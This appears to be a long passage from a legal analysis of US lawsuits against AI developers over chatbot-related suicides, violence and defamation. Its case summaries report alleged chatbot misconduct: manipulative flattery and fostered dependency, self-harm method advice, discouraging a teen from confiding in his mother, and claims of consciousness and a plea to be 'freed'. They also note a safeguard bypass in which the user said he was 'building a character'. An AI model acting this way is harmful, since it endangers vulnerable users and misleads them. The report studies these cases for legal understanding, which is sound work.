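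No appeals court reviewed the ruling. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, but Rinkerman reports that Conway refused in July 2025. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with most of its terms undisclosed.

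Both sides have still attached great importance to the decision. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers called it "truly historic". Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending a design-based analysis from social media to AI systems, a broad conclusion to draw from one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such suits could destroy the AI industry.

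### Google's motion in *Gavalas*

Google is now contesting the distinction Conway drew. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued the company over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to O'Brien (2026), the suit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, in a series of delusions that ended with his suicide. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports further allegations that Gemini convinced him that it was conscious, that the two were in love and that he had to free it from captivity.

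In May, Google asked a federal court in California to dismiss the case. According to *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026), Google argued that the complaint is framed around design but based on what Gemini wrote. It said such claims have consistently failed because courts want to avoid the "difficult" First Amendment questions raised by applying rules for tangible products to ideas and their effect on a listener. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a related argument, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability.

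The point about design is serious, and it has more force here than in *Garcia*. Jonathan Gavalas was an adult, so an age check, the design change easiest to separate from the chatbot's words, would not have helped him. His father could argue that a safer Gemini would never claim to be conscious and would end a conversation in which the user was planning an attack. Google can reply that a rule against claiming to be conscious is a rule about what a chatbot may say. An automatic stop is easier to defend as design, although the system would still have to analyze the conversation to trigger it.

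The argument from "dynamic outputs" is weaker, because Google chooses Gemini's training, filters and default behaviour for everyone, and a court can assess those choices even though the messages differ from user to user. The variation matters more to causation, because if the same model answers the same message differently on different days, it is harder to prove that another design would have prevented a particular reply.

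### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest group of pending claims is in the California state courts. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431, the Superior Court of California granted a petition on 3 February to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI under a single judge. The plaintiffs include families of people who died and users who survived. One of the suits is *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a teenager's suicide.

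OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiffs in two of the cases, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. It also stopped further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, the stage at which Conway had ruled on Character.AI. The word "product" in the proceeding's title does not decide whether ChatGPT is legally a product, and the petitioners had used the title "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation" in their papers.

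The petitioners' lawyers wrote their papers to fit a design theory. They said that ChatGPT fostered dependency through:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details;
- human-like mannerisms;
- "heightened sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter users and affirm their feelings;
- pressure to keep the conversation going;
- availability at every hour.

Memory and constant availability resemble the functions that the federal judge in the social media litigation treated as product features. Sycophancy is disputed because it is a general tendency produced by training but appears only in what the chatbot writes. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT gave people information about how to harm themselves. Under Conway's approach, this allegation is the most likely to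 fail as a product claim because it is about information.

More suits have followed, including one that Paul Hebert filed in May 2026, which Tech Observer describes as related to the coordinated cases. Hebert alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notices about suicide that it received in 2025. He pleads product liability, but failing to answer warnings sounds more like carelessness in running a service.

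The same questions may also reach a federal judge. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, while his mother's estate is suing in the coordinated state proceeding. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case because of the overlap. In April 2026 he refused, and according to Courthouse News he accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, but both suits include strict liability claims for design and warnings, so the two courts could answer that question differently.

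### The rights of listeners

The free-speech defense is strongest when it relies on the rights of the people who read a chatbot's messages. The First Amendment protects "speech" without specifying who or what must produce it, and courts have long recognized a right to receive information. On this view, it would not matter that a language model has no opinions. If a government banned ChatGPT from answering an adult's question about the causes of a war, it would be interfering with that adult's freedom to read the answer.

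Damages can have a similar effect to a ban. If a developer has to pay when a conversation about suicide ends badly, it may block the subject for everybody, including nurses and novelists. Character Technologies made this argument in its motion, comparing Garcia's suit to dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, argues that *Garcia* likewise "boils down to" whether a chatbot's words caused harm. It says chatbot output qualifies as speech under the Supreme Court's video game ruling because it communicates ideas through characters and dialogue. It also criticises Conway for relying on a speculative opinion that no other justice joined.

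Barrett's doubt about whether a human chose the message is only a partial reply, because she was discussing software that removes other people's posts and because a reader may value a text whoever or whatever composed it. Her doubt does weaken the separate argument that a company is expressing itself.

A better reply is that free speech has never protected all words from all lawsuits. Defamation claims concern only words, and in July a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation suit over the output of Google's AI. Another is that many design changes leave readers free to receive every idea they could before. Checking ages or adding a way to report problems may cost a company money, but an adult user loses little. A third is that in *Garcia* the company was invoking its users' rights against the family of a user who had died, which makes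 it harder to assume that the company speaks for all its users.

The listeners' argument should therefore defeat a claim that a chatbot ought never to have discussed some lawful subject, but not a claim about a missing age check. Claims about flattery and false intimacy fall in between, because a court could treat these behaviors either as defects in how the system behaves towards a vulnerable person or as matters of tone, which is part of speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff in a case over the Florida State University shooting has also asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

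### Can a tool avoid being a product?

Rinkerman notes that the widow in the Florida State University case cites OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product to argue in her complaint that product liability applies. That description proves little by itself, since banks also call their savings accounts products. OpenAI also publicly calls ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool", and the word "tool" may be more damaging. Product liability has long covered tools such as saws, and the court in *Winter* explained that flight charts are products because they are technical tools. A developer that compares its chatbot to a calculator or a compass therefore helps the plaintiff argue that the chatbot is a product.

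The two positions are consistent, though. A telephone line is a tool that a company supplies as a service, and an encyclopedia is a tool for finding information, but its contents are not a product under *Winter*. A developer can choose either comparison, but each has a disadvantage.

If the chatbot is a service, the developer keeps control of it. A hammer's maker cannot take it back after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can still change the model or close a user's account. Conway based the duty of care in *Garcia* partly on that kind of control. The widow's complaint similarly alleges that OpenAI negligently let the accused gunman keep access to ChatGPT when it could have suspended him. So the service label may spare a developer strict liability but make it harder to argue that only the user was in control.

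The comparison with an encyclopedia has a different problem, because the publisher in *Winter* neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas a chatbot's developer built the system that composes the answers. The developer could argue that the answers are the speech of the user who asked for them, just as a letter is the speech of the person who typed it and not of the word processor's maker. But the developer would then give up any claim to be speaking for itself and have to rely on its readers' rights alone.

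In the mushroom example, the developer's best argument would be that its chatbot is like a field guide, which the user should have read critically. The injured person would answer that a field guide shows several similar species for the reader to compare, while the chatbot gave one answer based on one photograph.

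## Do warnings and the user's own choices clear the developer?

When a user or the user's family sues over a chatbot, the developer can argue that the person knew what the tool was, had seen its warnings and chose how to use it. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 partly because the one person who read ChatGPT's false statement did not believe it. The company makes a related but weaker argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over a teenager's suicide. A warning that answers may be wrong helps the developer when the harm comes from believing a false answer, but the Raines are not suing because ChatGPT got its facts wrong.

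### The allegations in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He killed himself on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

*Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges that Adam came to confide in ChatGPT, was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March, and told it about several suicide attempts. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, called it "wise" to avoid opening up to his mother, and offered to help him write a note to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

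The parents blame the design. They complain about ChatGPT's memory and flattery, as the other families suing OpenAI do, but their most concrete allegations concern safeguards:

- ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, and OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm in the same way, but it never stopped one with Adam;
- OpenAI's rules for the model told it to refuse requests about self-harm, yet also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended;
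- OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a day before a Google event;
- OpenAI appears to have tested that model almost entirely with single questions, although the danger arose in long conversations.

Published figures support the allegation about testing. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question. In conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5%, according to a report that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. The gap suggests that OpenAI could have found the weakness earlier by testing the model the way people used it, but it does not show that a better-tested model would have saved Adam.

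The complaint also cites OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but gave the photograph he uploaded on his last night a score of zero. OpenAI could argue from that zero that an automatic cut-off would have failed that night. The parents can reply that months of earlier flags had given the company enough reason to act.

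### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal reports that the company called the death "a tragedy" but said a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that, by his own account, he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored.

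The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else", even arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The parents' complaint partly supports OpenAI's account of the facts. It quotes Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it describes several replies that suggested getting help. The parents argue that ChatGPT then continued the same conversation. The number of referrals therefore settles little, and a jury would want to know what ChatGPT said after each one.

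Adam's history matters more, though it does not clear OpenAI by itself. Under a long-standing rule of tort law, a person's existing illness is no excuse for making it worse. But the parents must still prove that ChatGPT made Adam's illness worse. They point out that the software flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. That increase is consistent with their account, but also with an illness that was worsening for other reasons while Adam described it to the chatbot.

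OpenAI's remark that people ignored Adam is riskier for the company. If a jury believes ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his mother, OpenAI will be blaming his family for missing something its product helped hide.

No judge is publicly known to have ruled on these defenses, and *Raine* has no publicly reported trial date. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that at a 24 July hearing in the coordinated California cases, plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, in litigation that could last years. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026), an article about the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

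### Suicide and the chain of causation

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. On this view, a person who deliberately ends his or her life makes a choice that nobody else answers for, even if somebody else's carelessness contributed to the despair. The rule protects, for example, an employer who carelessly mishandles a dismissal and could not have expected the worker to die. Courts have made exceptions in three main situations:

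- the defendant's wrong caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse;
- the defendant meant to cause severe distress, and the distress led to the death;
- the defendant had the person in its care, as a hospital or a jail does, and knew or should have known of the danger.

California's courts recognised the exceptions for uncontrollable impulses and intended distress in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Under that decision, a careless defendant is not liable if the person who died by suicide understood the act and could have held back. This could hurt the Raines' case, because their complaint describes weeks of planning, which a court might take as evidence of deliberation.

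OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, and it distinguished them from hospitals, which have patients under their care and control. A chatbot has even less control over a user's surroundings than a pastor does. But the Nallys' main complaint was that the pastors had failed to get their son help, while the Raines say that ChatGPT actively made things worse. Courts are much more willing to impose a duty on someone who creates a danger than on someone who fails to rescue a person from it.

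The Raines have another argument that does not require proof of an uncontrollable impulse. If a precaution exists to prevent a particular act, a company that neglected the precaution cannot easily use the act as an excuse. A psychiatric ward that forgets to watch a patient cannot blame the patient's choice, since guarding against that choice was the ward's job. The parents say automatic cut-offs for conversations about self-harm had the same purpose. A court would first have to accept that OpenAI owed Adam such a precaution. The judge in *Garcia* did find a duty of care, but the parties settled before anyone had to prove causation.

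The argument that users made their own choices should be stronger when the user was an adult. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the ages of the dead in five of the suits: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Nobody can argue that OpenAI should have kept the three adults off ChatGPT or told their parents. The adults' families may need evidence that ChatGPT itself produced the user's state of mind at the time of death, for instance by feeding a delusion.

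Even where suicide does not end the developer's responsibility, the developer can ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the person who died. California generally lets juries do this in product liability as well as negligence cases. Some courts do not allow it when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from self-harm, because reducing the defendant's liability would cancel part of that duty.

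### Terms of use and foreseeable misuse

Terms of use do little to show that a use was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids something has usually thought of it. OpenAI also had detection software with a category for self-harm, so it can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a conversation about it.

OpenAI has a better argument if Adam deliberately got around its safeguards. According to the parents' own complaint, ChatGPT once resisted a question and offered crisis resources, then answered after Adam said he was "building a character". OpenAI could call this a jailbreak. But the parents also allege that ChatGPT had already told Adam it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". If so, the chatbot had suggested the excuse to him. *Operational Agency* would also allow a jailbreak defense only if the safeguards were robust, and it is hard to call a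 safeguard robust if a single unsupported sentence can defeat it.

A developer might instead argue that the user accepted the risk by agreeing to its terms. This argument rarely works for physical injuries. Courts generally refuse to let the seller of a consumer product escape strict liability through a clause in its terms. Minors can also usually cancel their contracts, so a term that Adam accepted at 16 would give the developer little protection even if it covered his death.

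Similarly, a warning generally does not excuse a dangerous design in product liability law if the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. A saw labeled "keep fingers clear" may still be defective if a cheap guard would have prevented the injury. OpenAI's 100 referrals are evidence that it tried to protect Adam, but they do not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations.

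In the failure-to-warn claim, the parents say that warnings about emotional dependence and the limits of the safeguards would have let them supervise or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT. The referrals appeared in his private chats, where his parents did not see them. After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use and receive alerts about possible distress. This suggests that OpenAI could have reached parents, although US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement as proof of earlier carelessness.

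### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The case OpenAI won in Georgia involved almost no harm. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open Riehl's link. After more questions, it produced a summary with the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

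Riehl had many reasons to doubt the accusation. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew ChatGPT invented things and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the information available to that version of ChatGPT. Within about an hour and a half he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

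Walters sued OpenAI, and in January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) gave no reasons. The defense succeeded only after discovery, when Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes the three grounds for that judgment as independent, so Walters would have lost on any one of them.

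One ground was that the statement had no defamatory meaning. A libel claim requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", would not have believed the accusation without checking it. She added that Riehl himself had not believed it.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the system would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake no matter how hard it had tried to avoid them. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant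 knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to contradict this.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under oath that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling on fault may matter more to developers than the disclaimers do, since it would apply even if a reader believed the statement. But it depends heavily on a gap in Walters's evidence. Another plaintiff could hire an expert to show that a competitor checks accusations of crime against a source before displaying them. Goldman also points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard a court would judge it by, which may leave smaller developers worse off.

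AEI argues that the ruling rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. OpenAI tells users in its terms, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy." This is the tool defense, because it makes checking the user's job. The defense worked in *Walters* because Riehl checked the output.

### Defamation suits with other readers

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to compensation. It sued Google in March 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that can appear above Google's search results. The summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and the sources it cited did not support this. Customers cancelled contracts, according to the complaint, and the company wants more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back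 to Minnesota's state courts without deciding whether Google is liable.

A customer who cancels a contract presumably believed the summary. Someone who looks up a solar installer also did not set out to consult a chatbot and may not know that AI can invent answers. Google could still show that its summaries carried a notice, but it would have to argue that ordinary customers saw and understood it. OpenAI could use Riehl's own testimony to prove that he had seen and understood its warnings.

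The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its chatbots, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google cited *Walters* and argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements, and that the warnings were also evidence against malice. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

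Judge Meghan Adams left the question of whether the warnings were adequate until after discovery, because Starbuck's complaint had not mentioned any warnings and she could not tell which users had seen what wording. She noted that the Georgia court had evidence before it when it ruled, including evidence of what ChatGPT had shown Riehl. She also said that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. That rule removes part of the reasoning that helped OpenAI, but Google may still argue that no reasonable reader would have taken its chatbots' answers as fact.

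Starbuck can also argue, as Walters could not, that he had already alerted the company. He says he complained publicly about Google's chatbot in 2023 and wrote to the company twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is a weak defense against someone who has told the company about a particular mistake. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them, and that was enough at this stage.

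Other parts of his case look much weaker. Starbuck relies on one of Google's chatbots as evidence that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and he cites its "admission" that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him. A system that invents criminal convictions can also invent a user count or an admission. Adams accepted both allegations only because a complaint in Delaware has to describe something possible, not probable. Volokh and Bambauer call the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive", and the same complaint might have failed in federal court. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the decision does not settle that point.

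| | *Walters* | *Wolf River* | *Starbuck* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | One journalist | People searching for the company | Allegedly 2.8 million users |
| Did they know of the risk of error? | Yes, by the journalist's own account | Not yet established | Not yet established |
| Harm | None, as Walters admitted | Cancelled contracts, allegedly | Damaged reputation and fear of attack, allegedly |
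| Result so far | Summary judgment for OpenAI | Back in state court | Motion to dismiss denied |

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Whom a disclaimer binds

Walters never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the terms could not take away his right to sue. The disclaimers counted only as evidence of how Riehl understood what he read. A falsehood harms someone's reputation when people believe it, and Riehl, the only reader, did not believe this one.

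That protection would weaken once the statement was repeated to others. If Riehl had published the accusation, his readers would have seen it without ChatGPT's warnings. Under the traditional rule, someone who makes a defamatory statement is also responsible for repetition they could reasonably expect. OpenAI would have replied that Riehl was at fault for printing the accusation without checking it, against the terms he had accepted. That would have been a good argument against Riehl, but Walters could have sued both him and OpenAI.

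The same difference appears with physical injuries. Suppose the chatbot that wrongly called a wild mushroom edible also displayed a notice telling users to ask an expert. The user ignores the notice, eats the mushroom and faces a hospital bill of $80,000. A jury puts 40% of the fault on the user and 60% on the developer, so the user recovers $48,000. Suppose instead that the user served the mushroom to a dinner guest, who saw no notice and did nothing careless. With the same bill and division of fault, the guest could still recover the full $80,000, with $48,000 coming from the developer and $32,000 from the user who ignored the notice.

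Accepting a risk also requires understanding it, so a disclaimer is weaker against a child. Courts generally judge a child's carelessness by what they would expect of a child of the same age and experience. A 16-year-old can understand that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but it is much less certain that he can foresee becoming dependent on it or recognise that he has. According to the complaint in *Raine*, ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its system had no reason to treat him differently from an adult.

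Adults, too, can become attached to a chatbot they know is software. The accusation against Walters did no harm because Riehl knew not to believe it. But a sympathetic message can still affect a user who knows it comes from a machine, and a user in a crisis may be least able to act on a warning. A developer that relies on the user's knowledge in such a case should have to show that the user understood the particular danger and could still have avoided it.

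## Is the developer liable when a user harms someone else?

The victim of a crime has usually not accepted the chatbot's terms, seen its warnings or chosen to use it. The developer therefore blames the criminal, arguing that this person used a lawful, general-purpose tool to hurt someone. US precedents mostly favor companies that supply the same thing to everyone, but they are less favorable to a company that helped a particular criminal or knew what that person might do. No court is publicly known to have decided whether an AI developer is liable for a user's violence against someone else.

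### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed Tiru Chabba, a manager at a catering company, and Robert Morales, the campus dining director. In May 2026 Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in federal court.

Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. It describes hundreds of conversations over several months, in which Ikner discussed homework, loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and school shootings. According to the complaint, ChatGPT:

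- identified guns and ammunition in photographs he uploaded, and explained how the guns worked;
- told him when the student union was busiest;
- told him roughly how many victims bring a school shooting national attention;
- described, on the day of the attack, how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

Joshi argues that "any thinking human" who had read all this would have seen an attack coming. She says OpenAI could have built software that judges a user's intent instead of looking for keywords, and sent the most worrying conversations to human reviewers. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person likely to use it dangerously. The failure-to-warn claim looks weak, because a notice that ChatGPT might assist criminals would not have deterred a criminal, and Chabba could not have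 acted on it.

Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins filed complaints in the same federal court, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, that also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

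### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it filed motions against three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that it denied liability for the criminal use of factual information and said ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one". Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company. No ruling on these motions was publicly known by early December.

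OpenAI's point about factual information is partly about causation. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, a safer ChatGPT might not have saved anyone. Joshi's complaint gives this argument some support. A student at the university would probably know that its student union is busy at lunchtime. According to the complaint, the shotgun also failed to fire and the gunman switched to a handgun, so ChatGPT's instructions for the shotgun may not have contributed to either death. Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT flattered and emboldened him. This would be a better answer to OpenAI, because a reference book doesn't offer that kind of encouragement, but the ChatGPT answers she quotes are mostly factual in tone.

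The other part of the argument is about free speech. In *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professor Eugene Volokh collects decisions that rejected negligence claims over speech that allegedly led someone to hurt others. For example, the families of murder victims lost a case over violent video games, and other plaintiffs lost over a rap song and a television film. But these works went out to a general audience and did not answer questions from the person who hurt others.

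A plaintiff could cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

OpenAI's argument about foreseeability depends on which claim it is answering. For a claim about design, Florida courts ask whether a company's conduct created a general risk of this type of harm, so Joshi does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of this gunman. She told reporters that "OpenAI knew this would happen", according to Fortune (2026). For negligent entrustment or a duty to warn, she must show that OpenAI knew or should have known about this user in particular. She alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT failed to flag his conversations for review, which suggests that no employee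 read them before the attack.

### Florida's own suit and proposed penalties

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the *Complaint* (2026) in a state court in Highlands County. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Uthmeier calls ChatGPT dangerous in the 83-page filing and links it to mass shootings and suicides. He wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars.

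A state that seeks penalties because a company misled consumers about safety can have an easier task than a widow suing over her spouse's death, because the state generally does not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

On 28 September Uthmeier also asked the judge to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). This is an awkward remedy for harm done by an old model, since a new one may refuse dangerous requests more often.

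Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation in April, and said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI or someone who worked there had a guilty state of mind. An accomplice must generally intend to help the crime, which is very hard to show if no employee knew of it.

New legislation could avoid that difficulty. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". The law's reach would depend on how it defined "participate". If the definition covered any useful answer to a criminal, a company could be liable because its chatbot provided a map or explained some chemistry.

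### Companies that serve everybody

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading US case on companies whose general services help a killer. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute. Islamic State had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew.

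The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting a wrong requires consciously and culpably taking part in it and trying to make it succeed. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and their recommendation software matched posts to people regardless of content. Leaving the group's accounts up was at most a failure to act. The family also showed no close link between the platforms and the nightclub attack.

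The Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that US manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels and did nothing to stop it. The justices unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. Designing guns that might appeal to cartel members was weak evidence of assistance because lawful buyers like them too.

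By contrast, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use. The company had sold to him for years and encouraged large orders.

Copyright law has a comparable rule for devices with both lawful and unlawful uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programs. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a program to watch later. ChatGPT would pass that test easily. But OpenAI can close a user's account, whereas Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it.

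For that reason, *Cox v. Sony* (2026) may help developers more. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and Cox let many of them keep their connections. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court set aside the award but upheld part of the liability verdict. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, not if it merely knew that some customers would infringe. Plaintiffs can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

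A developer could argue by analogy that complaints about a user do not make it responsible for what the user does next. The analogy is limited because Cox carried data between its subscribers and other people, while ChatGPT composes a reply to each request. *Cox* is also a copyright ruling, and *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* are about knowingly assisting a wrong. Joshi is suing mainly for carelessness and defective design, which require no intention to help anyone commit murder. The three rulings make an aiding-and-abetting claim very difficult but do not affect most of her case.

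### When staff know about the user

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, employees allegedly did know. The plaintiff, a San Francisco woman who is suing anonymously, says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he used it to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. Her complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes at length, gives this sequence:

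- In August 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account.
- The next day an employee reviewed the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting, and restored it.
- On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing.
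- In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

A court found him unfit to stand trial, and Doe sued in April, when he was about to leave a psychiatric facility. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That appears to conflict with the report Doe says she made five months earlier. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

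Doe's allegation that OpenAI restored the account is more damaging than a complaint that it failed to notice something, because giving a dangerous person access again is an act rather than a failure to act.

Volokh is still sceptical of most of Doe's claims. Her injuries appear to be emotional, and negligence and product liability usually require physical harm. He also thinks the First Amendment may bar claims based on what ChatGPT wrote. He suggests that she might do better by suing for defamation over the false reports, which she had not done. The First Amendment objection is weaker against claims based on the decision to restore the account, but Doe also asks the court to forbid whole categories of output.

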